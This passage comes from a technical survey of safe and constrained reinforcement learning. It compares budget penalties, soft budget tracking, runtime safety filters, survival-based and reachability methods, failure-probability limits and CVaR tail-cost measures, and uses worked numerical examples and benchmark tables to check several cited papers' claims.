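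Jiang and colleagues use a milder penalty. A run with total cost D loses λD if D exceeds the budget and nothing otherwise, whereas an ordinary Lagrange multiplier penalizes cost in every run. They compare the methods on a small problem with a budget of 4 and three routes. Two routes earn a reward of 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. With an infinite penalty, the agent always takes the third route. This is right if every run must stay within the budget but too cautious if only the average counts, since taking one of the other routes half the time would earn an average of 5.5 at an average cost of exactly 4.

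The milder penalty doesn't produce that mixture either. A higher-cost route is worth 8 − 5λ and the lower-cost one is worth 3, so the agent's preference switches completely at λ = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier, the lower-cost route is worth 3 − 3λ instead, and the switch comes at λ = 2.5. (In the paper's version, each route keeps a minimum probability of 10 per cent, so the safe policy earns 4 at an average cost of 3.4, which the paper misstates as 3.8.) Jiang and colleagues count the lower λ as an advantage because it should bring training into the safe region sooner.

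They also prove that the average cost stays within the budget if λ is at least

(best unconstrained reward − best reward with no overspending)/φ,

where φ is the budget minus the largest average cost that runs within the budget can contribute. In the example this is (8 − 3)/(4 − 3) = 5. But φ is zero if some policy can use up the budget exactly in every run, as a robot in the running example might by being unsafe in exactly 25 steps. No finite λ then carries the guarantee. If nearly all runs cost exactly 25, a single overspent run in a thousand is enough to push the average over the limit.

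On two Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a budget of 15, the method earned the most reward of the four algorithms tested and met the budget. CPO earned about as much reward but exceeded the budget. The tested version of the method also used a cost critic to reject actions whose predicted total cost was over the budget, so its success can't be credited to the penalty alone.

### Why exact tracking can fail

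Exact tracking suits a budget that must hold in every run, but it can fail when the limit applies to the average. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses the remaining budget δ to rule out actions before the agent chooses. The agent may take action a in state s only if Q*(s, a) ≤ δ, where Q*(s, a) is the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from s if the agent takes a first. If nothing in the environment is random, this rule together with exact tracking allows every deterministic policy that meets the limit and no policy that violates it.

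Suppose a robot with a budget of 25 can enter a hall that is equally likely to be empty or crowded. Entering adds no cost, and costs are not discounted. Once inside, even the most careful policy incurs a cost of 40 if the hall is crowded, but it can avoid all cost if the hall is empty. The expected minimum cost is 20, so the rule lets the robot enter.

| Hall | Lowest further cost | Budget with exact tracking | Budget with soft tracking |
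|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Crowded | 40 | 25 | 45 |
| Average | 20 | 25 | 25 |

With exact tracking, the robot in the crowded hall has 25 units left and no permitted action. If it falls back on the most careful policy, it incurs 40 units. In the empty hall it may use the full 25, so its average can reach 32.5 even though it followed the rule wherever it could.

Brahmanage and Kumar propose soft budget tracking, which updates the budget to

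δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a))/γ.

The new budget is the least the robot can spend from its new state, plus whatever slack it had before. Entering the hall leaves a slack of 25 − 20 = 5, so the robot gets 5 units in the empty hall and 45 in the crowded one. It always has a permitted action, and the budgets balance on average:

c + γE[δ′] = c + γE[V*(s′)] + δ − Q*(s, a) = δ,

because c + γE[V*(s′)] is Q*(s, a). Applying this step repeatedly shows that the expected discounted cost never exceeds the initial budget. The same idea sets the starting budgets, so that a crowded layout gets more than an open one.

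The guarantee covers only the average, so a run through the crowded hall can cost 45, which would break a limit of 25 on every run. The guarantee also concerns discounted cost, so the slack grows during safe steps just as z does. Soft tracking can be stricter than the average constraint requires, because it allows the same slack whatever happens. Suppose each extra unit of cost earns 3 units of reward in the empty hall and 1 in the crowded hall. The best policy would take on 10 extra units in the empty hall and none in the crowded one, for an average gain of 15. Soft tracking allows 5 in each, for an average gain of 10. In a grid world where Brahmanage and Kumar could compute the true optimum, the reward lost to soft tracking was small and shrank as the agent's movements became less random.

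Brahmanage and Kumar's practical algorithm learns from recorded data. It first estimates V* and Q* while ignoring rewards. It then gives each recorded action a random budget large enough to permit it, and trains a reward-seeking policy on the resulting data. This avoids a Lagrange multiplier, and one policy can work with many budgets. But the guarantee assumes exact values of V* and Q*, and nothing in the program blocks a forbidden action. Brahmanage and Kumar rely on the policy staying close to its training data, which contains only permitted actions.

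The method's average cost was within the limit on all 38 offline test tasks, and it earned the most reward of the safe policies on 16 of them. But on one button-pressing task, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit with a spread of ±2.10, so some evaluations must have been far over the limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a simulated ship on about two years of vessel tracks from the Singapore Strait, with a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. The simulated ship's rate of close encounters was 26 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the human captains, and it reached its destination in 88 per cent of runs. Three other methods had fewer close encounters, at 11 to 23 per cent, but arrived in at most 73 per cent of runs. The other ships replayed their recorded paths and could not react, so the encounter rates are hard to apply to real traffic.

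### Per-step thresholds at run time

A budget can also restrict an agent that has already finished training. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, puts a filter between a trained policy and the environment. At step t of an episode of T steps, the filter computes the threshold

τₜ = g × (remaining budget)/(T − t),

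where g is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. (The paper adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the proposed action has an estimated cost above τₜ, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

This keeps every run within the budget if the cost estimates are right and a safe enough alternative always exists. The survey's theorem requires each step to cost no more than the whole remaining budget, and the filter meets this condition because it allows each step only an even share of what remains. Tomashevskiy's own proof instead assumes that the thresholds add up to no more than the budget, an assumption that is often false. If a robot in the running example incurs no cost and g is 1, its thresholds add up to about 187. The run still stays within the budget because no step can cost more than what remains.

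Using up the budget also doesn't tighten the filter, contrary to Tomashevskiy's description. While the filter works, the budget part of the threshold can never fall, so only g can tighten the threshold. An agent that uses exactly its even share of the budget leaves the same share for every later step, and one that uses less leaves a larger share.

An even share of the budget per step is a sensible rule for small graded costs, but it gives an odd result when violations are rare and each step's cost is either 0 or 1. The threshold starts at 25/1,000 = 0.025, so the filter blocks every unsafe step. If the robot incurs no cost, the threshold reaches 1 when about 25 steps remain, and the filter then permits a violation at every step until the end.

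In four driving simulators, the filter cut the average collision rate of a trained policy from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. This is weak evidence for budget-based thresholds, because the filter was compared only with the same policy without a filter, and a fixed threshold might have done as well. Tomashevskiy also does not report whether episodes stayed within the budget. The published standard deviations are largely the same for collision rates, near misses and distances to other vehicles, which is implausible for such different quantities.

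### Survival as a substitute for a budget

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite approach and does without a record of spending. At each step, an imaginary process continues with probability

α = e^(−λc),

where λ here sets how severely a violation counts and is not a Lagrange multiplier. Training multiplies the step's reward by α and the discount factor by α as well, so a violation reduces the value of everything that follows. At λ = 0.9, one unit of cost leaves 41 per cent of the later reward and two units leave 17 per cent. The constraint is a minimum probability that the process is still going at a random time, which the method draws with the usual discount weights.

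This suits limits that apply to each step. The paper tests it on three simulated human bodies that learn to walk, with limits on speed, joint torque and the force of the ground on the foot. Violations fell close to zero. On the largest model, which has 90 muscles, the best gait matched human recordings about as well as that of a specialised method (62.9 per cent compared with 64.6 per cent). Training reached that point after 21 million steps instead of 90 million.

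Survival is a poor measure of total cost, though. Suppose the only possible cost is an accident in the first step, and that λ and the survival probability are both 0.9. If an accident costs 1 unit, its probability must be 17 per cent, and the average cost is 0.17. If it costs 1,000 units, its probability must be 10 per cent, and the average cost is 100. Once an accident costs more than a few units, increasing its cost hardly lowers survival, so in general no survival level can guarantee that costs stay within a budget.

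The two measures agree in one special case, when the cost accumulated by the random time follows an exponential distribution. A limit d on discounted cost is then equivalent to a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + λd), which is 0.31 for the rescaled budget of 2.5 and λ = 0.9. The paper tests how closely this holds by fitting a curve to the costs of agents trained without a constraint. The curve should start at 100 when γ = 0.99, meaning that practically every run has incurred some cost by the random time. It started at 81 for a running half-cheetah and 77 for a four-legged ant, but at only 21 for CarButton, where a car presses buttons.

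For the eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the paper converted the episode cost limit of 25 into a per-step threshold of 25 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.25. Dividing the limit evenly over an episode of 1,000 steps would give 0.025, a tenth of that. But where a step costs either 0 or 1, every unsafe step violates both thresholds. The agents were therefore trained with no allowance for unsafe steps, although the test allowed a total cost of 25 per episode. The next table shows episode cost and then reward for the paper's two algorithms, VT-MPO and AS-SAC, after one million steps. CPO trains on a cumulative limit, and MPO has no constraint.

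| Task | VT-MPO | AS-SAC | CPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 1.3; 829 | 0.4; 2,779 | 20.0; 1,522 | 254; 1,136 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1.6; 2,021 | 0.2; 2,608 | 18.2; 1,163 | 979; 8,654 |
| Point robot, reach a goal | 59.6; 15.6 | 57.6; 25.6 | 32.8; 8.2 | 56.5; 28.0 |
| CarButton | 303; 15.5 | 311; 0.1 | 41.0; −0.8 | 250; 26.0 |

On the speed-limit tasks, both survival methods left nearly all of the budget unused. VT-MPO looks needlessly strict on the ant, since CPO earned almost twice as much reward there while staying within the budget. But AS-SAC earned far more than CPO with hardly any violations, so an unused budget does not always mean lost reward.

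On CarButton, the survival methods' cost was about 12 times the limit, higher than that of the algorithm with no constraint. Adjusting λ did not help. In a separate test of AS-SAC with λ fixed at five values from 0.005 to 0.5, only λ = 0.1 met the limit, with a cost and a reward of zero. At λ = 0.2 the cost was back up to 143. After three million steps with the default settings, AS-SAC met the limit on CarButton with a cost of 4.0, but its reward was −1.6. The extra training helped more on the point robot's task, where AS-SAC had a reward of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3.

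The mismatch between survival and total cost probably explains only part of the CarButton failure. None of the eight algorithms compared met the limit on that task after one million steps, although the four trained on cumulative or tail-cost limits came much closer, with costs of 32 to 62. Even the best reference result after ten million steps had a reward of only 0.1 at a cost of 11.9, so the task may offer very little reward to any current method that stays within the budget. The curve-fitting check also does not reliably predict failure. On a racing-car task, the curve started at 0.5, much further from 100 than CarButton's, yet both survival methods met the limit.

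## The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state

For some kinds of harm, one occurrence is a failure. If a robot knocks a person over, it matters little whether the contact lasts one step or twenty. In such cases, people judge the agent by its failure probability, the chance that an episode contains at least one unsafe step, and limit it to some δ, such as 5 per cent.

Small risks add up under this criterion. A robot with an independent 0.001 chance of failing at each step completes 1,000 steps safely with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37, so it fails in about 63 per cent of 1,000-step episodes. To keep that failure probability within 5 per cent, its risk per step would have to be below about one in 19,500.

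The average episode cost is a poor indicator of this probability. A robot with a 2.5 per cent chance of being unsafe at every step has an average cost of 25 and is virtually certain to fail. A robot that is unsafe throughout 2.5 per cent of its episodes and safe in the rest has the same average cost but fails in only 2.5 per cent of episodes.

### Counting every violation

Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. A failed episode counts once towards the failure probability and at least once towards the expected number of violations, so

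P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

This is the union bound, and any algorithm that limits an undiscounted total cost can enforce E[N] ≤ δ. How conservative that constraint is depends on how violations are grouped, because

E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) × (average number of unsafe steps in failed episodes).

The expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], is an upper bound on the probability of failure. If each of 1,000 steps carries an independent risk of 0.001, E[N] is 1 and the failure probability is 0.63, so the bound is too high by a factor of only 1.6. It is much looser when violations come in clusters. Suppose a robot enters a hazard in 4 per cent of its episodes and takes 20 steps to get out. It meets a 5 per cent limit on the probability of failure, but its E[N] is 0.8, which is 16 times that limit. If it were trained to keep E[N] within 0.05, it could enter the hazard in at most 0.25 per cent of episodes, and it might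 lose a lot of reward as a result.

### Charging only for the first failure

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, avoid this overcounting by ending the episode at the first failure. Reaching an error state has a single terminal cost of 1, and nothing else has a cost. The total is therefore 1 in a failed episode and 0 in any other, and its average from state s is exactly the failure probability ρ(s). This average obeys the Bellman recursion

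ρ(s) = E[c + ρ(s′)]

with no discount factor, and it stays finite because the total can't exceed 1.

When failure ends the episode, failing early can increase the total reward. In Geibel and Wysotzki's main application, a tank feeds a distillation column, and the reward at each step is minus the squared deviation from the ideal outflow. A failed episode collects no more of these penalties, so only the limit on risk discourages early failure.

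Their algorithm maximises ξV − ρ, where V is the expected reward and ξ is a weight that works like the inverse of a Lagrange multiplier. It starts at ξ = 0, which gives a policy with the lowest risk it can find, and then raises ξ until the risk from some starting state exceeds the limit. If V is discounted and ρ is not, the best action can depend on the time, and learning may oscillate. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore also define a discounted risk,

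ρ_γ(s) = E[Σ γᵗcₜ],

which is the probability of failing before a random stop. Suppose a robot is certain to fail at step 300. At γ = 0.99, its discounted risk is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049, so it passes a 5 per cent limit. The table compares the three measures over 1,000 steps.

| Behaviour | Failure probability | Expected unsafe steps | Discounted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 risk at every step | 63% | 1.0 | 9.1% |
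| Certain failure at step 300 | 100% | 1.0 | 4.9% |
| 5% risk in the first step, none later | 5% | 0.05 | 5.0% |
| 20-step hazard, entered at a random time in 4% of episodes | 4% | 0.8 | 0.4% |

By discounted risk, certain failure at step 300 looks slightly safer than a 5 per cent risk at the start.

To fix this, Geibel and Wysotzki keep two risk estimates for every state. The program learns with the discounted one and uses the undiscounted one to decide when to stop raising ξ. This is an early form of the hybrid that combines discounted gradients with an undiscounted budget, and it has the same weakness. The check rejects the robot that fails at step 300, but it can't make the learner find a better policy. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent and the only alternative has a 10 per cent risk of failure in the first step. At ξ = 0 the learner chooses certain failure at step 300, because its discounted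 risk is 0.049 and the alternative's is 0.10. The program then measures a true risk of 100 per cent and wrongly reports that no policy can meet the limit.

They tried the remedy on a six-by-six grid with error states along two edges, where 21 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction. With a limit of 13 per cent, the remedy produced the same policy as learning with the undiscounted risk. The test is mild because few failures can come late on such a small grid. For the tank, which runs for a fixed number of steps, they discounted neither reward nor risk.

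### Converting a probability limit into a budget

Ending every episode at its first failure is not always convenient, and Mestres and colleagues instead use the conversion mentioned earlier, from a probability limit to a cumulative one. For an episode of T steps, they set the cost of a step to

1 − δ/T in an unsafe state and −δ/T in a safe one,

and require the expected discounted total to be at most zero. The negative part is simply the budget, spread evenly over the steps. If Uₜ is 1 when step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, the requirement is

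E[Σ γᵗUₜ] ≤ (δ/T) × Σ γᵗ.

Without discounting, the right-hand side is δ, and the union bound gives a failure probability of at most δ. With discounting, the failure probability can exceed δ by at most

δT(1 − γ)/(2γᵀ).

For a fixed T, this excess is of order δT(1 − γ) as γ approaches one. With 1,000 steps, γ = 0.9999 and δ = 5 per cent, the exact form of the bound limits the probability of failure to 5.3 per cent. At γ = 0.999, the limit is 8.6 per cent. For lower γ, the factor γᵀ in the denominator dominates. The paper's experiments with a humanoid robot used δ = 10 per cent, γ = 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps, which give a bound of about 300 per cent.

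The tightening described earlier removes this excess by dividing the allowance δ/T by the average of γ^−t over the episode. For the humanoid, this average is about 30, so the allowance shrinks from 0.0002 to 0.0000067 per step. A robot that could fail only in its first step would have to keep that risk below 0.07 per cent, although the real limit is 10 per cent.

The method did much better in experiments than these bounds suggest. Humanoids learned to walk, squat and crawl with far fewer violations than under ordinary PPO, and the trained policies worked on a real humanoid and a real drone without further training. On the squatting task, the method was safer than both CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well when the penalty was well chosen, but the right penalty varied greatly between tasks.

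One likely reason for the gap is that the program averages the discounted future cost over stretches of 24 or 32 steps from all parts of the episodes, instead of measuring it from the start of each episode. Early and late violations therefore get similar weights, which brings the constraint close to an undiscounted one. The program also uses a smoothed cost that rises as a safe robot nears the edge of the safe region. When Mestres and colleagues used the plain indicator of a failed episode instead, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse.

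### Learning whether failure is avoidable

A car 10 metres from a wall has not hit anything yet. But if it is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 10 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable. Reachability methods learn to recognise such states. They use a safety margin g(s), for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in unsafe states. The value of a state is the smallest margin along the best possible future:

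V(s) = min{g(s), max over actions of V(s′)}.

If V(s) is at least zero, some policy can avoid failure forever. The car has a margin of 10, but its V(s) is negative. Because the formula takes a minimum rather than a sum, a collision at step 900 counts as much as one at step 1.

This recursion is hard to learn from because it can have many solutions. If a robot circles among safe states with a margin of 5, any constant V up to 5 satisfies V = min{5, V}, so training may settle on a wrong number. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a discounted version from earlier work, which has only one solution:

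V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over actions of V(s′)}.

They learn a form of it for the agent's current policy, taking the worst case over disturbances. In the limit as γ approaches one, the states with V ≥ 0 are those from which the policy stays safe.

At a fixed γ, some doomed states pass as well. Suppose the margin is 1 now and −1 after an unavoidable failure n steps away. Applying the formula n times gives

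V = 1 − 2γⁿ.

At γ = 0.99, this value is at least zero once the failure is 69 or more steps away. If the margin after failure is −10 instead, V = 1 − 11γⁿ, and a state passes only if the failure is at least 239 steps away. The result depends on how the designer scales the margin. The test errs only by passing unsafe states, because a state from which the agent can stay safe always has a value of at least zero. Requiring V ≥ 0.9 would catch the failure in the first example up to 298 steps ahead, but it would also reject a robot that could stay safe forever at a margin of 0.5.

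The version for random environments has a further problem, because it averages V over the next states. Suppose the margin is 1, and each step has a 1 per cent chance of a permanent failure with a margin of −1. At γ = 0.99, V is about 0.005, so the state narrowly counts as safe, although the robot is almost certain to fail within 1,000 steps. Assuming the worst possible outcome at every step avoids this but may rule out every useful action.

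Rao and colleagues build safety into the task by capping the value of future reward at the safety value. They report near-zero violations on simulated control tasks with adversarial disturbances.

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, learn a probability instead of a margin. Their agent must work out from experience which of several tasks it faces, so its state includes its beliefs about the task. The safety value is the probability of never having a violation, and the discounted version obeys

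V(s) = (1 − γ) + γE[V(s′)] in a safe state, and V(s) = 0 in an unsafe one.

The discounted safety value is the probability of no violation before a random stop, which equals one minus the discounted risk. Li and colleagues prove that the equation defining it has a single solution, and that for any given policy it approaches the undiscounted probability as γ approaches one. The theorem doesn't include a bound on how close γ has to be. A policy that is certain to fail at step 300 has a true safety value of 0, but its discounted value is 0.951 at γ = 0.99. To bring that below 0.05, γ would have to exceed about 0.9998.

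Discounting can still be useful for comparing risks in a run without end. A constant risk per step of 0.001 or of one in a billion makes eventual failure certain, so the undiscounted safety value is 0 in both cases. With γ = 0.99, the discounted values are 0.91 and almost exactly 1.

Li and colleagues also use the safety value as a filter, replacing any proposed action whose value is below 1 − δ with one from a policy trained only for safety. The filter checks every step, but it can still intervene too late. Suppose a one-way corridor ends in certain failure after 300 steps. Entering it has a value of 0.951, so a filter with a threshold of 0.95 lets the robot in. A few steps later the value falls below the threshold, but by then the robot can't turn back.

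In the experiments, a simulated cheetah robot had to discover its direction or target speed while obeying a speed limit. The method kept violations near zero, whereas a standard method with a Lagrange multiplier reduced them, but not to near zero. However, a robot that is moving too fast can usually slow down within a few steps, so these tasks hardly test delayed failures.

Discounting causes fewer problems when the value measures whether the agent safely reaches a target region, rather than whether it avoids unsafe states forever. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trains a backup policy to reach a small region where a simple controller is known to keep the agent safe. In a deterministic environment, a state's value is βᴺ if the backup policy gets there safely in N steps, where β is the discount factor, and 0 if it never does. A low β reduces the value of a success, but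 never to 0. If outcomes are random, discounting can still rank a policy higher even though it is less likely to reach the region. At β = 0.99, a 50 per cent chance of arriving in 10 steps is worth 0.45, while certain arrival in 100 steps is worth 0.37.

The method's guarantee does not depend on how accurately it learns these values. While the robot is running, the program simulates the backup policy from the current state and permits only actions that keep a safe recovery available. In a test where a simulated quadrotor flew a loop under a 3-metre ceiling, the method had no violations in 10,000 episodes, whereas CPO was safe in 70 per cent of its episodes. The quadrotor also followed its intended path more closely with a learned backup policy than with a hand-designed one, with a position error of 0.59 metres compared with 1.34. However, the program needs an accurate model of the robot's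 dynamics.

### Training for zero cost

*SB-TRPO* needs no such model. It sets the budget to zero, where discounted cost, episode cost and failure probability all define the same feasible set. The agent must then reach that set while still learning to do the task. A Lagrange multiplier works poorly here because cost can never fall below a limit of zero, so λ can only rise. CPO can also get stuck. For example, if a room is dangerous only for a careless robot, CPO's recovery steps may teach the robot to avoid the room before it learns to cross it carefully.

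*SB-TRPO* requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the usual limit on how far the policy may move. The fraction is 75 per cent in the main experiments, so if the cost is 8 and one update could bring it down to 6, the new policy must have a cost of at most 6.5. The update can use the rest of its allowed movement to increase reward.

In practice the algorithm mixes a step that favours reward with one that favours safety. If the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the safety step would lower it by 2, a mixture with 83 per cent of the safety step lowers it by 1.5. For a finite problem with exact updates, the paper proves that the cost converges to the lowest possible value and the reward to the best available at that cost. Setting the required fraction to 100 per cent reproduces CPO with a zero limit and loses the guarantee on reward.

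The experiments compared *SB-TRPO* with ten other algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium, all with a limit of zero. The table shows, for *SB-TRPO* and CPO, the share of the latest 50 training episodes that had no violations.

| Task | Safe episodes, *SB-TRPO* | Average cost, *SB-TRPO* | Reward, *SB-TRPO* | Safe episodes, CPO | Reward, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 99% | 0.28 | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
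| Point robot, push a box | 79% | 8.0 | 0.43 | 77% | −1.6 |
| Car, push a box | 71% | 14 | 0.53 | 93% | −1.4 |
| Point robot, reach a goal | 68% | 18 | 2.4 | 86% | −1.5 |
| Car, reach a goal | 66% | 18 | 2.1 | 82% | −0.89 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100% | 0.0003 | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 98% | 0.87 | 49 | 99% | −3.8 |

*SB-TRPO* clearly gets more done than CPO on most tasks, but it is also less safe on three of the harder ones. Raising the required fraction increased safety but reduced reward.

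In the two goal-reaching tasks, the same agent looks much safer by average cost than by probability of failure. An average cost of 18 is well within the benchmark's usual budget of 25, yet about a third of the episodes contained a violation. Dividing the average cost by the share of failed episodes gives about 55 units of cost per failed episode, so the violations were heavily clustered in those episodes. The union bound would be useless here because it only shows that the failure probability is at most 18.

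With a zero budget, these failures can't come from a mismatch between constraints. The paper attributes them partly to rare cost signals and noisy gradients, and recommends additional safeguards when the agent is in use. A zero target still seems better than a loose one if any violation is a failure. When trained with a limit of 15, the other algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. But *SB-TRPO* has no setting for a positive limit, so someone who would accept a 5 per cent failure probability can't specify that.

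### Safety rules in temporal logic

Many safety rules depend on the order of events. For example, a hospital robot must not enter a ward until it has disinfected itself. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for such rules that combines statements about single moments with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". "Always no collision" is the criterion discussed so far, and "always eventually at the charger" requires the robot to keep returning to its charger. The agent's score is the probability that a run satisfies the rule.

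A program can track such a rule with a small automaton, a machine whose state records the relevant part of the past. The ward rule needs three automaton states: not yet disinfected, disinfected, and broken. If the robot's state includes the automaton's state, breaking the rule means reaching an unsafe state. Geibel and Wysotzki's terminal cost then works for any rule that a finite run can break irreversibly.

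Discounting that cost can change which policy is best. Suppose route A breaks the rule with certainty after n steps, while route B breaks it with probability 0.1 in the first step and never afterwards. B is better, but A has the lower discounted cost whenever γⁿ is below 0.1. At γ = 0.99, this happens when n is 230 or more. As in the earlier example of two routes, a larger penalty doesn't help, and for any γ below one, a long enough delay reverses the order. In a finite environment, a γ close enough to one gives the right order, but how close it must be depends on probabilities that a learning agent doesn't know.

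Rules without a deadline are also hard to learn from experience, with or without discounting. Suppose route A has a collision risk of either zero or one in a billion per step, and the agent doesn't know which. Over an endless run, route A satisfies "always no collision" with probability one in the first case and zero in the second. If route B satisfies the rule half of the time, the agent should take A in the first case and B in the second. But even in the second case, a million steps on route A would pass without a collision 99.9 per cent of the time, so they barely help the agent tell the two cases apart. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, route A's probability of satisfying the rule differs by only about one in a million between the two cases, so mistaking one for the other hardly matters.

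Long-run average cost avoids the problem with delays. If every step after the rule is broken has a cost of 1, the average cost per step tends to 1 in any run that breaks the rule, however late the break comes, and is 0 in any other run. The expected average therefore equals the probability of breaking the rule, which is 1 for route A and 0.1 for route B.

Rules about recurring events need more care. Suppose a robot must keep returning to its charger and earns a reward of 1 for each visit. A policy that visits every 100 steps always satisfies the rule and has an average reward of 0.01 per step. A gamble that strands the robot with probability 0.5 and otherwise lets it visit every 10 steps averages 0.05, so the robot takes the gamble. The designer can correct this by having the automaton track the time since the last visit and give a reward of 1 in every step where that time is at most, say,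 200. The safe policy then averages 1 and the gamble 0.5. This replaces the original rule with one that has a deadline, and the designer has to choose a deadline that a good policy can meet.

The average-cost algorithms described earlier do not fit this translation easily. Once a rule is broken, it stays broken, and this violates the main assumption of their theory, just as permanent damage does.

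## Average cost and the worst episodes

A policy can keep its average episode cost within budget while a few episodes go far over it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, which is within the budget of 25, but the average over its worst tenth of episodes is 100.

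One way to describe the bad end of a distribution is a quantile, which finance calls the value at risk. At level α, it is the smallest number that the episode cost exceeds in at most a fraction α of episodes. In the example the quantile at α = 0.1 is 0, because exactly a tenth of the episodes cost more than 0. It would still be 0 if those ten episodes cost 1,000 each. CVaR doesn't have this blind spot, because it averages the costs of the worst fraction α of episodes:

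CVaR_α = min over η of {η + E[max(0, C − η)]/α},

where C is the episode cost and η is a threshold. The quantile is always one of the thresholds that reach the minimum. In the example, every η from 0 to 100 gives η + 0.1 × (100 − η)/0.1 = 100.

CVaR equals the mean episode cost at α = 1 and approaches the highest possible episode cost as α shrinks towards zero. The example policy has a CVaR of 20 over its worst half of episodes, 50 over its worst fifth and 100 over its worst tenth, so whether it meets a budget of 25 depends on α.

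If the CVaR is within the budget, so is the mean, and at most a fraction α of episodes exceed the budget. In the other direction there is only a weak guarantee. The worst tenth of episodes can't contribute more than the whole average cost, so

CVaR_α ≤ mean/α.

So a mean of 25 allows a worst-tenth cost of up to 250. Guaranteeing a worst-tenth cost of at most 25 through the mean alone would require a mean of at most 2.5.

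### What a price on average cost misses

The Lagrange multiplier λ responds to the gap between the average cost and the budget. This gap is 10 − 25 = −15 for both the example policy and a policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode, so λ falls by the same amount. The policy updates can't distinguish their costs either, because C(π) is the same for both in the objective R(π) − λ(C(π) − d). If the erratic example policy earns slightly more reward, it scores higher on this objective at every λ.

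An agent can even exceed the limit in most episodes while its average cost stays below it. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two steps, where each move brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the limit on cost is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, but in 81 per cent of episodes it moves twice and exceeds the limit.

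### Tails of standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the tail is. They trained five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with the usual budget of 25 and ran each finished policy for 100 new episodes. The algorithms were CPO, FOCOPS (the first-order method of Zhang, Vuong and Ross), and versions of PPO, TRPO (a trust-region method) and SAC (an off-policy method that encourages varied actions) with a Lagrange multiplier. In PointGoal1, a simple robot reaches goals among hazards. PointGoal2 is a harder version, and in PointButton1 the robot presses buttons.

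The last column below follows from the two before it. It gives the average cost of the episodes outside the worst tenth.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Reward | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Other nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
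| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

In the nine results, the cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But eight of the nine also exceeded the limit on mean cost, which an ordinary benchmark table would have shown. In seven of those eight, the average cost was above 25 even without the worst tenth of episodes.

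Among the earlier results, only CPO on PointGoal1 combined an acceptable mean cost with a bad tail. Two more cases come from a later experiment in the same study, on PointPush1, a task where the robot pushes a box. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a worst-tenth cost of 76. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming assembled, had a mean of 20 and a worst-tenth cost of 204. They give the ratio of OQ-SAC's two figures as 10.2, but it can't exceed ten, so the excess must come from rounding. Virtually all of OQ-SAC's cost on this task therefore came from a tenth of its episodes.

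These three policies also earned little or no reward. The study shows that the mean can hide a very bad tail, but it has no example of a navigation policy that did its job well, met the limit on the mean and still had a bad tail. *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder case. On a similar goal-reaching task, PPO-Lagrangian earned about 60 per cent of the unconstrained reward at a mean cost of 24.5, within the limit of 25, while the worst half of its episodes averaged 30.1.

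### Learning the tail of future cost

Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), the method that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the average in SAC-Lagrangian with an estimate of the tail. Its cost critic predicts both the mean Q_C and the variance V of the discounted cost that follows a state and action. The variance can be learned step by step because the squared future cost also obeys a recursion,

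E[C²] = c² + 2γc E[C′] + γ² E[C′²],

where C′ is the cost from the next state onwards. Treating future cost as normally distributed, WCSAC then estimates its CVaR as

Γ = Q_C + k√V.

The factor k depends only on α. It is 0 at α = 1, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. The policy shifts towards actions with a high Q_R − λΓ, and λ rises when Γ is above the budget.

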